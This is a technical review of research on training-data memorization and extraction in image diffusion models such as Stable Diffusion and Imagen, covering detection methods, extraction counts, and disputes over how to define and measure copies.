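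$$\hat{x}=\frac{x_T-\sqrt{1-a_T}\,(x_T-g\,s\,x)}{\sqrt{a_T}}\approx g\,x$$

At the usual setting of $g=7.5$, the first estimate is thus roughly the training image at 7.5 times its proper strength. A revised version of the paper gives the first estimate more precisely as $\mu+g(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average training image. Guidance therefore exaggerates the differences between the memorized image and that average.

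This also helps explain why Webster's first score works. Kim and colleagues found that the network's noise prediction nearly matched the starting noise for ordinary prompts but differed more from it for memorized ones.

Because the first estimate is exaggerated, each run takes in too much of the same training image too soon and loses the differences that came from its starting noise. The network then receives similar inputs from every seed, makes similar predictions and moves all the runs toward the same image. To measure this, the team split the partly denoised image at each step into a share of the training image and a share of the starting noise. For memorized prompts under guidance, the training image's share rose faster than in the theoretical schedule, and the noise disappeared much earlier. The excess of the training image correlated with the team's memorization score at 0.92.

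Some of this correlation is expected because of how the team built the score. Half of it measures how closely the images match the training image, and half measures how closely images from different seeds match one another, so anything that removes the starting noise will raise the second half. The visible copies at the first step are more direct evidence. The team also found the same pattern with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step and with two other models, Stable Diffusion v2.1 and Realistic Vision. If copies settle this early, Carlini and colleagues probably missed few of them by using larger steps to save time.

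The guidance setting matters more. Kim and colleagues found that copying was consistently weaker with guidance switched off ($g=1$), so an audit without guidance would understate how much the model copies in normal use. The developers' default script uses 7.5, and an auditor should either keep that value or report the one used instead.

It is harder to judge from these experiments how often copies appear at the first step, because the prompts came from a list Webster made by looking for captions that work in one step. A caption whose copy emerged only later would have been less likely to make the list. Carlini and colleagues found their captions with full-length runs, which did not favour early copies, so testing those captions would give a fairer estimate.

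## Separating copies from new images

The investigator has 500 images for each caption and must decide whether any are copies, without consulting the training data. Carlini and colleagues did this by looking for images that recur across seeds.

### Finding groups of matching images

For each caption, the filter measures the distance between all 124,750 pairs of the 500 images and links the pairs that are close enough. The description of the filter doesn't give a cut-off distance, so an auditor has to find one by trial. The filter then looks for the largest clique, a group in which every image is linked to every other, and flags the caption if that clique has at least ten images. It ranks the flagged captions by the mean distance between the images in their cliques, so that the auditor can check the closest matches first.

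A single matching pair of generated images already suggests memorization, but to reduce false alarms, Carlini and colleagues looked for cliques, groups in which every pair matches. A clique of ten has 45 matching pairs. Accepting any connected group would also allow chains in which each image resembles the next but the first and last look quite different.

### Comparing images tile by tile

Carlini and colleagues found that the l2 distance, the obvious measure for the links, caused many false alarms. Many generated images share the same grey background, for example. Because the l2 distance averages over all pixels, two images with a large matching background can have a small distance even if their subjects differ.

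Their solution was to cut each image into 16 tiles of 128 × 128 pixels, compare matching tiles and keep only the largest distance:

$$d_{\text{tile}}(a,b)=\max_{1\le k\le 16}\ \ell_2\big(a^{(k)},b^{(k)}\big)$$

where $a^{(k)}$ is tile number $k$ of image $a$. Suppose that two images match exactly in 15 tiles and differ by 0.5 at every pixel of the last one. Their l2 distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15\times 0^2+0.5^2}{16}}=0.125$$

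which is below the 0.15 that the team used to confirm copies. Their tiled distance is 0.5, so the filter would not link them.

Tiles help only when the images differ clearly in at least one tile. If a caption asks for a plain background with little on it, different images may match in every tile. Low-contrast textures can also cause false matches. If the pixels in two unrelated pictures of a pale carpet vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the pictures differ by only about 0.07 in every tile. Differences are also averaged within each tile, so a difference of 0.5 confined to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels gives a tiled distance of only 0.125. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some groups of images were close in tiled distance without being near-perfect copies.

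The measure is so strict that it also misses some real copying. In a template copy, the region that varies can push the tiled distance above the cut-off by itself. Cropping may also cause misses, because Stable Diffusion was trained on random square crops of non-square images, and different seeds might reproduce different crops of the same picture. A shift of a few pixels is hardly visible but can change the pixel values a great deal.

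### What a threshold of ten misses

Carlini and colleagues chose the minimum clique size by hand, to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. The cost of that choice is easy to work out under two simplifying assumptions. Each seed independently returns the copy with probability $q$, and all copies are close enough to link. The chance that the filter flags the caption is then

$$P(\text{flagged})=\sum_{j=10}^{500}\binom{500}{j}\,q^{\,j}(1-q)^{500-j}$$

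The table compares the original threshold with two lower ones.

| Seeds that return the copy | At least 2 matching images | At least 5 | At least 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 71% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 96% | 56% | 3% |
| 2% | over 99% | 97% | 54% |
| 4% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The filter therefore finds captions that reproduce their training image fairly often, but almost never finds those that do so for only one seed in 200. Even these figures are a best case, because two copies that are each within a certain distance of the original may be up to twice that distance apart, so some real copies won't link to each other.

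A lower threshold would catch more copies but also more chance matches. The original run contained about 44 billion pairs of images. If one unrelated pair in a billion fell below the distance cut-off, a threshold of two matching images would produce about 44 false matches, in a study that found about a hundred copies. Ten unrelated images would hardly ever match by chance. But a threshold of ten does little to prevent false matches when a caption asks for a plain background, because such a caption can produce hundreds of similar images.

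Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, criticize the threshold based on their results with Stable Diffusion v1.4. They recognized some generated images as copies of particular training images even though the copies appeared fewer than ten times, and in some cases only once. But they generated only 25 to 50 images per prompt, so a copy that appeared five times might well have appeared 50 times or more in a run of 500. The copies that appeared once are better evidence that the original filter would miss some copies.

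One caption can produce copies of more than one training image. Some short product phrases returned several different templates, mixed with new images. Copies of different pictures don't form a clique together, so if a caption produced nine copies each of two training images, neither group would be large enough and the filter would flag none of the 18.

Yarkoni and colleagues' own filter avoids both problems by accepting cliques of two. A segmentation model first masks the part of the product that is likely to vary, such as the print on a T-shirt. The filter then links images whose remaining parts have CLIP embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.95. It finds template copies that the tiled distance would reject, but it depends on the segmentation model finding the right region. They report that the model often failed to do so, and they searched by eye for the copies the filter had missed.

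### How accurate the original filter was

Carlini and colleagues compared the ranked images with the training data to count the real copies. At the top of the ranking, they identified 50 memorized images with no false positives. Precision was still above 50 percent when they went far enough down the list to include every copy they found.

A precision above 50 percent is a strong result because copies were so rare. With about a hundred copies among 350,000 captions, it means fewer than about a hundred false alarms, or less than one per 3,000 captions.

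The figures may still be slightly too high. The team tuned the clique size by hand and don't mention setting aside separate captions for tuning, so the threshold may suit this run better than another. Precision also doesn't measure missed copies. Carlini and colleagues inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked images by eye but didn't estimate how many copies remained among captions that the filter never flagged.

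### Detectors that use the model's internals

Later detectors need far fewer images per caption, often just one, but most require white-box access. Researchers usually test them on Webster's 500 candidate prompts, mixed with ordinary ones. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They also report the share of memorized prompts that the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary ones.

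Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how much the prompt changes the network's noise prediction:

$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \epsilon_c(x_t)-\epsilon_{\varnothing}(x_t)\right\rVert_2$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction without it, and $T$ is the number of steps measured. A memorized prompt pulls every seed towards the same picture, so the difference is unusually large. The sampler already computes both predictions for guidance, which makes the test almost free for whoever runs the model. With one step of one image, it reached an AUC of 0.960 and caught 76 percent of the memorized prompts, in about 0.2 seconds.

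Wen and colleagues compared this with a reduced version of the 2023 filter. Tiled pixel distances between finished images gave an AUC of 0.66 with 4 images and 0.68 with 32. Replacing pixel distances with the copy-detection measure SSCD raised these to 0.88 and 0.94. They did not look for cliques of ten among 500 images, so the test is weak evidence against the original filter's precision. But the results suggest that the pixel measure was a larger problem than the number of images. Many of the listed prompts produce template copies, which pixel distances handle badly regardless of the number of images.

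Two methods from 2026 extend the idea. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, argue that the size of the difference is a good signal only at high noise levels, where the probability the model assigns to images falls off about equally in all directions. At low noise it falls off much faster in some directions than in others (the "anisotropy" of the title), and the size alone can hide this. They therefore also measure the angle between the prompt's effect and the prediction without a prompt. For a memorized image the two should point the same way, since the prompt only reinforces the prediction the network already makes without it.

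Asthana and Belagiannis's score is a weighted sum of the size at high noise and the cosine of the angle at low noise. The investigator must be able to run the network at chosen time steps, but doesn't have to generate an image. With one sample of noise, the score reached an AUC of 0.994 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and identified 93.5 percent of the memorized prompts. On v2.0 the figures were 0.953 and 79.1 percent. The theory is less convincing than the results, because it describes inputs that are nearly clean images, whereas they save time by feeding the network pure noise with the time step set as if little noise remained.

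Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Broken Memories* that copies often come out visibly damaged, with broken details or oversharpened edges. They trace this to guidance, which turns the large predictions for memorized prompts into oversized steps. PLMS, the sampler used in the original attack, makes the damage worse because it reuses each noise estimate in later steps. Other samplers can produce clean-looking copies even though their steps are also too large.

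Their detector measures how far the compressed image moves at each step and compares this with the usual movement at that step:

$$s_t=\left|\frac{\lVert z_t-z_{t+1}\rVert-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right|$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly denoised image, and the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ come from about 50 ordinary prompts. The caption's score is the largest $s_t$ over the run. An investigator needs the intermediate images but not the network's separate predictions. With one image per prompt and all steps measured, the AUC was 0.986 and the detector caught 90 percent of memorized prompts. With eight images, these rose to 0.9995 and 99 percent. The advantage over Wen and colleagues' older score was small, and with one image the older score caught slightly more prompts (91 percent).

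This damage may also cause the clique filter to miss some memorized captions. If PLMS damages copies differently for different seeds, their pixels may differ too much for the filter to link them.

### Telling memorization from a plain background

Uniform backgrounds can also mislead detectors with white-box access. Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* that a prompt asking for a black background makes those pixels nearly constant in every image, even if the model has memorized nothing. They tested a detector that measured only how little the model lets each pixel vary. It performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.861, and caught 8 percent of memorized prompts.

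Kim and Lee then subtracted the same measure taken without the prompt, which removes restrictions that come from simple image content. The AUC rose to 0.997 and the share caught rose to 98 percent. This improvement shows why repetition needs a baseline, which the clique filter lacks. They also show mathematically that Wen and colleagues' score approximates this subtraction, which may explain why that simple score works so well.

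*JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to work without the baseline. The test slightly shifts all the values in one channel of the noisy compressed image and measures how much the network's estimate of the clean image shifts in response. The estimate shifts by almost the same amount in ordinary regions but much less in memorized ones. On a scale where 1 is a full response, the median on Stable Diffusion v1.4 was 0.88 for ordinary images and 0.41 inside copied templates. The test works after 5 of 50 steps, but it produced false matches on uniform studio backgrounds when used to mark copied regions.

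The table gives the published results for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with four images, or four samples of noise, per prompt.

| Method | Access needed | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tiled pixel distance, as tested by Wen and colleagues | Finished images | 0.659 | 29% |
| SSCD distance, as tested by Wen and colleagues | Finished images | 0.878 | 53% |
| Size of the prompt's effect (Wen and colleagues) | Noise predictions, first 10 steps | 0.998 | 98% |
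| Size and angle (Asthana and Belagiannis) | Network run on pure noise | 0.999 | 98% |
| Size of each step (Huang and colleagues) | Intermediate images, all steps | 0.998 | 98% |
| Pixel freedom minus baseline (Kim and Lee) | Network and its derivatives, last step | 0.997 | 98% |
| Response to a shift (Mahajan and colleagues) | Network, step 5 | 0.946 | 87% |

### Why the published scores can mislead

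Repeat tests of the white-box scores have produced lower results than the almost perfect ones in the table. Mahajan and colleagues ran Kim and Lee's published code and obtained an AUC of 0.969 instead of 0.997. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.902 for Wen and colleagues' score at the first step. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the score flagged 52 percent of the listed prompts, compared with 76 percent in the original one-image test.

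Part of the difficulty comes from the prompts used for testing. Mahajan and colleagues tested 400 prompts, 181 of which produced no verified copy with any of four seeds. On the 191 prompts that reproduced either a template or the caption's own image, their detector and Kim and Lee's four methods all had a perfect AUC of 1.000. The overall differences between these detectors came from the remaining prompts, including 28 that returned another caption's image with only one or two of the four seeds.

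Four seeds are too few to show that a prompt doesn't produce copies, since a prompt that reproduces its training image for 10 percent of seeds would produce no copy in four attempts about two times in three. The detectors still scored most of the 181 unverified prompts higher than ordinary prompts, with AUCs of about 0.89 to 0.93. Some of these prompts may therefore produce copies on rare occasions, and running each with 500 seeds would help to identify them.

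Not every miss is due to poor labels. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* also reports results that count a prompt as memorized only if its images matched the training image (an SSCD score above 0.5). At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of ordinary prompts, the first-step score still missed about 45 percent of those memorized prompts.

Copies are much rarer in practice than in these tests, which is a larger problem for an auditor. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent across 350,000 captions would produce 3,500 false alarms, or about 35 for every real copy even if the detector missed none. The original filter produced fewer false alarms than copies. A newer detector might do as well at a stricter threshold, but a test with 500 ordinary prompts is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 3,000. The ordinary prompts also come mostly from photo captions, users' prompts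 and text written by GPT-4, which may give different results from the captions of heavily duplicated shop pictures.

It therefore makes sense for an auditor with white-box access to use these detectors to shorten the list of captions, much as Webster did with his one-step scores, and then check the remaining captions with the clique filter. An auditor with access only to finished images can't use most of these detectors, but can replace pixel distances with SSCD.

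### Memorized images that rarely appear

Any filter that works on generated images will miss a training image that the model never generates. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello tested for such images directly in *From Modes to Memories* (2026). They feed a candidate image to the denoising network at a fixed noise level, then repeatedly feed the output back in. If the network has memorized the image, the output stays close to it even at high noise levels. Their score is the highest noise level at which the output still stays close.

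The test used models trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a few extra pictures, each repeated 1 to 32 times. Among 100,000 generated samples, the extra pictures appeared only if the training set held at least about eight copies. The new score detected many of those that never appeared. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of similar pictures outside the training set, it detected 88 percent of the most unusual ones (coloured handwritten digits) and 26 percent of the extra CIFAR-10 pictures.

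Differences in how often the model generates each image may help to reconcile the conflicting findings about outliers. An unusual image can leave a strong trace in the network after only one or two copies, yet almost never appear in the output, because the model generates images roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in training. A search that relies on sampling would then find mostly duplicated images.

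The method can't extract images because the investigator must already have them, but a developer can still use it to audit its own model. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, a version that scores each part of the image separately achieved an AUC of 0.997 in distinguishing known exact copies from other training images, and 0.993 for template copies. The sample included only 70 exact copies and 24 template copies. López Amado and colleagues found that Wen and colleagues' much simpler score reached 0.999 for both types.

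## What was recovered from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The filter only predicts that an image is a copy, and confirming this requires comparing it with the training image. For Stable Diffusion, Carlini and colleagues went through the flagged images in order of rank and measured the ordinary l2 distance, rather than the tiled version, between each one and the original. They counted an image as extracted if the distance was 0.15 or less.

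Ninety-four images met the distance threshold of 0.15, and the team checked by eye that all of them were near-copies. They also looked through the 1,000 highest-ranked images without applying the threshold and found 13 more, for a total of 107.

A threshold of 0.15 is fairly loose. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, it allows a typical difference of about 38 levels per pixel. Ordinary JPEG compression changes a picture by about 5 levels (a distance of 0.02), and the Ann Graham Lotz portrait differed from its original by about 8 (0.031). The examples the team chose to print all have distances below 0.05, so they may look better than the average copy. The team had to check matches by eye because two different pictures with the same plain background can fall within 0.15 of each other.

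Cropping can instead make a test miss real copies. Because Stable Diffusion trained on random crops, there may be no single original to compare with. A photograph in the common 3:2 format, scaled to a height of 512 pixels, is 768 pixels wide and has 257 possible square crops. If the model reproduces the left side and the auditor compares it with the centre, even a perfect copy may fail. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proper check has to try every alignment. Webster also found that some obvious copies failed his automatic test because their cropping or scale was slightly different.

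The ranking suggests that looking further down the list would have found few additional copies. Down to the last of the 107 copies, more than half of the candidates were real. If the list had one entry per caption, the last copy was therefore among roughly the first 214 entries, and the team inspected nearly 800 more without finding another. There could still be many copies that the filter never flagged.

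Webster's search offers a rough check on the original count of 107. He found 71 exact copies of the captions' own images, although he started with almost six times as many captions. Either most of the exact copies come from the most heavily duplicated images, or his one-step screening missed some. He also found 37 cases in which a caption returned an exact copy of a different training image. The original count may leave out some copies like these, because a comparison with the caption's own image would miss them.

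### Other totals in circulation

Many readers will have seen the figure 109 instead. It comes from the first version of the paper, in which Carlini and colleagues reported 94 images and "a further 13" but gave the total as 109. They corrected the sum in the conference version, but Yarkoni and colleagues still list the old figure in their June 2026 comparison of attacks.

Press reports added to the confusion about how many images were extracted. Slashdot's *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns* quotes an Ars Technica article that gives "94 direct matches and 109 perceptual near-matches". The 109 include the 94, so the total is 109, not 203. The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates from training material* puts the total at 103, which matches neither version of the paper.

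Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) write in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* that the attack needed 175 million images to find "just 50 memorized images". Fifty is the number of copies ranked above the first false alarm, and is less than half the number that the extraction team confirmed. It measures how well the filter ranks its candidates. Kowalczuk and colleagues also write that nobody has shown memorization in other large diffusion models, which overlooks the Imagen result in the extraction team's paper.

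*GenAI Confessions* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025) tests a membership inference method on 74 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 appears to have memorized. That number is the size of the test set, not a new estimate of the extraction yield.

### What the recovered images show

Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58 percent of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion, or about 62 images if the percentage refers to all 107. Another 17 percent showed products for sale, 14 percent were logos or posters, and the rest were other art or graphics.

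The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz was her Wikipedia profile picture. Its training caption was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", but her name alone was enough of a prompt to reproduce it.

These percentages don't show that Stable Diffusion memorizes faces more readily than other subjects. Carlini and colleagues don't say what the 350,000 images in the search depicted, and portraits of public figures may be common among the most duplicated pictures on the web. The strict pixel comparison also detects copies of some subjects more readily than others. Webster's template copies were commonly shop pictures, so counting template copies would probably raise the share of products.

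All the recovered images were already public, and the team printed only pictures of public figures who had knowingly put them online. But images can be online without the consent of the people they show. The team notes that LAION contains medical images of several patients that were released unintentionally, and warns that a model trained on medical data would probably leak medical images.

About 35 percent of the recovered images carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use. Another 61 percent had no notice of their own, but the general copyright terms of the websites that hosted them may still apply. Several images had a Creative Commons licence that permits copying if the user credits the creator, links to the licence and indicates any changes. Stable Diffusion can return such an image without any of the information that the licence requires.

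### How often the recovered images had duplicates

The team also counted each recovered image's near-duplicates in the training set. Comparing 107 images with all 160 million training images required about 17 billion comparisons, even before trying different crops. They used a stricter threshold of 0.1, which still matched almost all pictures that differed only by JPEG compression or a small change in brightness or contrast.

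Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. One hundred copies make up less than one in a million of the training images, so a developer who looked at random samples of the data would be very unlikely to notice them.

Stable Diffusion may also memorize pictures with fewer than 100 duplicates. The search selected the most duplicated images, so it had little chance of finding memorized images with only a few copies. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues say the duplicate counts should be taken as an upper bound.

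It is also hard to tell from these counts how quickly the risk rises with duplication, because the team do not report duplicate counts for the captions that failed. If most of the 350,000 images had over 100 near-duplicates, then having that many would be a very weak sign that the model had memorized a particular image.

The duplicate counts may be too low. The formal definition of eidetic memorization uses the same threshold to identify a copy and to count its duplicates, but the team used 0.15 for copies and 0.1 for duplicates. Some images would have had more duplicates at 0.15. The counts also leave out most of the two-billion-image collection used early in Stable Diffusion's training.

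### The Imagen result

Carlini and colleagues ran the same procedure on the captions of Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated training images and identified 23 of those images as memorized. They didn't publish any of the copies because some of Imagen's training data was private. They also didn't report the distances, the duplicate counts or the subjects of the 23 images, so readers can't examine these results as closely as those for Stable Diffusion.

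The two large models yielded 133 training images, including the three unduplicated outliers from Imagen. In the abstract, the team write that they extracted "over a thousand" training examples from state-of-the-art models, but most of these came from the small CIFAR-10 models, which yielded 1,280. The team found the CIFAR-10 examples by comparing the generated images directly with the training set, which an outside attacker could not do.

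### Rates per caption, output and training image

The same results can look alarming or negligible depending on what they are divided by. The table uses totals of 107 images recovered from Stable Diffusion and 23 from Imagen. It assumes training sets of 160 million images for Stable Diffusion and 860 million for Imagen.

| Recovered images as a share of | Stable Diffusion | Imagen |
|---|---:|---:|
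| Captions tried | 1 in 3,300 (0.03%) | 1 in 43 (2.3%) |
| Images generated | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| Training images | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 37 million |

Imagen appears to leak about 75 times as many training images as Stable Diffusion per caption tried, but Stable Diffusion appears to leak about 25 times as many relative to the size of its training set. The comparison reverses because the team tried only 1,000 of Imagen's captions, a smaller search than it ran on Stable Diffusion.

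Journalists most often quote the rate per caption. Two of the researchers, Eric Wallace and Vikash Sehwag, discussed it with Gizmodo, whose article *Researchers Prove AI Art Generators Can Simply Copy Existing Images* reports a memorization rate of 0.03 percent. That rate is for captions of heavily duplicated images, under a filter that misses some copies, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user's prompt would return a training image.

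The researchers counted each recovered training image once, however many times the model copied it. The Decoder misreads this count when it reports that 103 of the 175 million generated images could be considered plagiarized. Each recovered image came from a group of at least ten near-identical outputs, so Stable Diffusion produced at least 1,070 copies across 107 captions, or one in every 164,000 outputs. If all 500 outputs for each of these captions had been copies, the share would have been one in 3,300. The true share for these captions lies between the two, and copies from captions that the filter missed would add to it.

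The rate per training image is a minimum, because the team tried the captions of less than 1 percent of the images. It also depends on which images count as training data. If the denominator is the two-billion-image collection, the rate falls to about one in 19 million. Counting near-duplicates raises the rate, because the recovered pictures had many in the training set. If each had 100, they would represent 10,700 training files, or about one in 15,000 of the 160 million.

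### Whether Imagen leaks more

Carlini and colleagues conclude that Imagen is less private than Stable Diffusion. The extraction rates, 2.3 percent for Imagen and 0.03 percent for Stable Diffusion, are poor evidence for this. The Imagen search used the top 1,000 captions in its duplicate ranking, while the Stable Diffusion search used 350,000 and went much further down the ranking. If copying becomes more likely with more duplicates, almost any model will have a higher rate among its top 1,000 captions than among its top 350,000.

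The team don't report how many of Stable Diffusion's 107 copies came from its own top 1,000. If 23 did, the two models would have had the same rate, which is quite possible. Webster, Simon and colleagues ran a small test on 100 of the most duplicated images and found several copies with only nine seeds per image, which suggests a rate of a few percent. However, they judged the copies by eye and may not have chosen the images at random, so this is only weak evidence.

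Even comparing the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in each dataset could be unfair, because those in one dataset may have many more copies than those in the other. A fairer comparison would use pictures that the two models were trained on equally often.

Carlini and colleagues' explanation is that Imagen was larger and trained for longer on a smaller dataset, but the published training details support only part of this. Imagen was trained for 2.5 million steps, while the stages that led to Stable Diffusion v1.4 add up to about 1.17 million according to CompVis, with the same number of images per step. But Imagen's dataset was so large that the model was trained on each image-caption pair only about six times on average.

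Of Stable Diffusion's training steps, 934,000 were at full resolution. If those steps drew evenly on the 160 million images, each image was used about 12 times. The real number must vary, since the developers used different subsets at different stages. On these figures, the average training image was repeated about twice as often for Stable Diffusion as for Imagen, so repetition would not explain a higher rate in Imagen.

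Model size is a more plausible explanation. Imagen's base model has more than twice as many parameters as Stable Diffusion. When Carlini and colleagues trained models of different sizes on CIFAR-10, membership inference identified 17 percent of the training images for the smallest model and 43 percent for the largest, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. But the rate did not rise steadily with size, and a model may be vulnerable to membership inference without reproducing its training images.

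The two systems also process text differently. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, while Imagen uses T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues treat such differences as irrelevant to their extraction results. Kim and No later cast doubt on this by tracing part of Stable Diffusion's copying to the way it pads captions for CLIP. Gizmodo implies another explanation, that Stable Diffusion's developers had removed duplicates from the training data, but the developers' model card shows that this is wrong for v1.4.

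The outlier experiment is better evidence that Imagen leaks more, because it avoids the problem of unequal duplication. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000. If attempts on both models had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all three successes coming from Imagen would be about one in 9,000.

But that calculation assumes that Stable Diffusion's 10,000th most unusual image was as easy to extract as its 500th. If only the top 500 are comparable, three images were extracted from Imagen and none from Stable Diffusion. If both models were equally likely to leak, all three would come from Imagen by chance about one time in eight. The result is therefore evidence that Imagen leaks more, but three images are too few to estimate how much more.

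A fair test would use pictures and captions that appear in both training sets, which should be possible because both drew on LAION. It would group the pictures by how often each model was trained on them, then use the same number of seeds and comparable guidance settings for both models. It would also measure distances between images at the same size, because shrinking two pictures averages out their fine differences and makes the same threshold easier to pass. Carlini and colleagues don't say whether they compared Imagen's images before or after enlarging them.

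Only Google could run the Imagen half of this test, but anyone could run Stable Diffusion on its 1,000 most duplicated captions. At the speeds given earlier, generating 500 images per caption would take 100 to 320 hours on one A100. The original team could partly answer the question without generating anything, by counting how many of the 107 copies came from the first 1,000 captions.

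## Deciding what counts as a copy

Carlini and colleagues counted 107 copies by measuring pixel distances and checking by eye, but a different rule would have given a different total. Later researchers disagree about how much of an image has to match to count as a copy, and about how much similarity to expect when a model has memorized nothing.

### Copies with one region changed

Template copies often come from online shops, which show one photograph in many versions. Print-on-demand sites, which sell goods such as T-shirts and phone cases with a design the customer chooses, use software to lay each design over a stock photograph. The training data then contains many images of the same furnished room or person in a T-shirt, with only one region changing, and a model may learn to reproduce everything except that region.

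Duplicate searches often miss variants of the same product picture because a new carpet or print shifts the CLIP embedding, and the pair's similarity may then fall below the cut-off. Yarkoni and colleagues found that existing lists of LAION duplicates left out many such variants. In *MemBench*, a collection of prompts known to trigger copies, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) often found over 100 pictures on the web with the same layout but different colours. LAION removed duplicates by comparing web addresses, which doesn't help when each version has its own address.

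Whole-image distance fails for a similar reason. Suppose that a carpet fills 30 percent of a picture, that the model gets its colour wrong by 0.4 at every pixel, and that everything else matches perfectly. The l2 distance is

$$\sqrt{0.3\times0.4^2}\approx0.22$$

which is above the limit of 0.15, so the picture doesn't count as extracted.

Webster came across template copies because some captions produced a sharp picture after one step, as memorized captions do, but the picture didn't match the caption's own training image. He therefore used each generated image to search LAION's two billion English-captioned pictures for its nearest neighbours, and masked the region that varied:

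$$L(x,c,m_x)=\min_{k\le K,\;j\le J}\big\lVert m_x\odot\big(\mathrm{kNN}(\mathrm{Gen}(c,r_j),k)-\mathrm{Gen}(c,r_j)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathrm{Gen}(c,r_j)$ is the image generated from caption $c$ and seed $r_j$, and $\mathrm{kNN}(\cdot,k)$ is that image's $k$-th nearest neighbour by CLIP embedding. The mask $m_x$ is 0 in the region that varies and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score is the smallest masked difference over all neighbours and seeds.

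Webster's threshold for exact copies was a mean squared error of 0.12, which he describes as slightly looser than the original 0.15. The original threshold is an l2 distance, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. If his pixel values ran from −1 to 1, 0.12 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 0.17, which would fit his description.

Masking makes false matches more likely. Masked pixels add nothing to the difference, and the formula doesn't correct for the size of the mask. If the mask hides three-quarters of a picture and every remaining pixel is off by 0.3, the l2 distance is only 0.15. Trying many neighbours and seeds also raises the odds of a chance match. Webster used software to draw the masks but guarded against false matches by selecting the candidates himself. He kept only images with an extremely close neighbour and left out textures and all-white backgrounds.

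The test also rejects some obvious copies, such as those with a slightly different crop or a small distortion. One Midjourney image narrowly missed the threshold even though the model produced almost the same picture every time. Webster often saw patches of training images reappear in a different part of the picture, which a fixed mask can't detect.

### Comparing images with a neural network

SSCD depends much less on exact alignment because it compares embeddings instead of pixels. Somepalli and colleagues tested it against nine other networks, using artificial copies mixed with other images. In one test, they kept one square patch of each picture, about a fifth of the area, and had a diffusion model paint the rest. They scored how well each network found the original, with 100 meaning that every correct match ranked first. SSCD scored 96 and a CLIP network scored 9. When they cut out objects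 or backgrounds, altered them and pasted them into other pictures, SSCD's score fell to 67.

Many later studies count a generated image as a copy if its SSCD score against a training image is above 0.5. For example, Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that about 1.2 percent of the images passed this threshold. They note that simple textures caused several false matches.

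SSCD is meant to detect copying, but Hong and colleagues warn that its scores partly reflect what a picture shows. Two independent photographs of a lighthouse may therefore score higher than a photograph of a lighthouse paired with one of a cat.

A single score for the whole image works poorly when the image combines several sources. Somepalli and colleagues give the example of a generated image with a car from one training picture and a tree from another. Its embedding can't be very close to both unless the two training pictures are also close to each other, which they may not be. Yarkoni and colleagues found real cases, including a person whose tattoo came from one shop photograph and whose hair came from another.

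### What people recognize as copied

Yarkoni and colleagues had identified their template copies largely by eye, so they asked 70 volunteers to check them. Each question showed one of 56 source images beside two generated images, and volunteers chose which of the two appeared to contain copied elements, with "both" and "none" as options. Usually, one generated image was the suspected copy and the other was a control made from the same prompt with a different seed. Each volunteer answered 18 or 19 questions, giving about 23 answers per source image.

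The volunteers' answers supported the team's labels. The team then plotted the votes against l2 distance and SSCD, marking the threshold earlier researchers had used for each. They conclude that both measures can miss copying that people easily see, because the changed region dominates the score and the copied part may be only in the background. Webster's edge test also frequently missed such copies.

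This is good evidence that the likeness is visible, but weaker evidence that the model memorized those particular pictures. The participants came from the researchers' personal networks, and the wording of the question encouraged them to look for copying. More importantly, the controls were other generated images. The study did not compare the generated images with similar product photographs that the model was not trained on. Pictures of a folded beach towel on sand look much alike, so people might find "copied elements" in some of those too.

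### Adding a baseline

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, make the same objection to similarity scores. A score of 0.4 or 0.6 means little without knowing what scores to expect for images the model has not memorized. They built a test that supplies this baseline and applied it to Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the 61 *MemBench* images they could still download. Hong and colleagues had used reverse image search and a human check to confirm that these images were copied.

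The test works as follows:

1. For each suspected image, generate pictures from its trigger prompts (typically about 21 pictures) and measure the SSCD score of each against the suspected image. Take the median.
2. Do the same for control images, which are heavily duplicated LAION pictures that the model has not memorized. Compare each control's pictures with the control itself. Majhi and Bagchi used 300 controls with 12 pictures each.
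3. Count how many controls score at least as high as the suspected image, and turn the count into a p-value.
4. Sort the p-values of all 61 images and apply a correction for testing many images at once.

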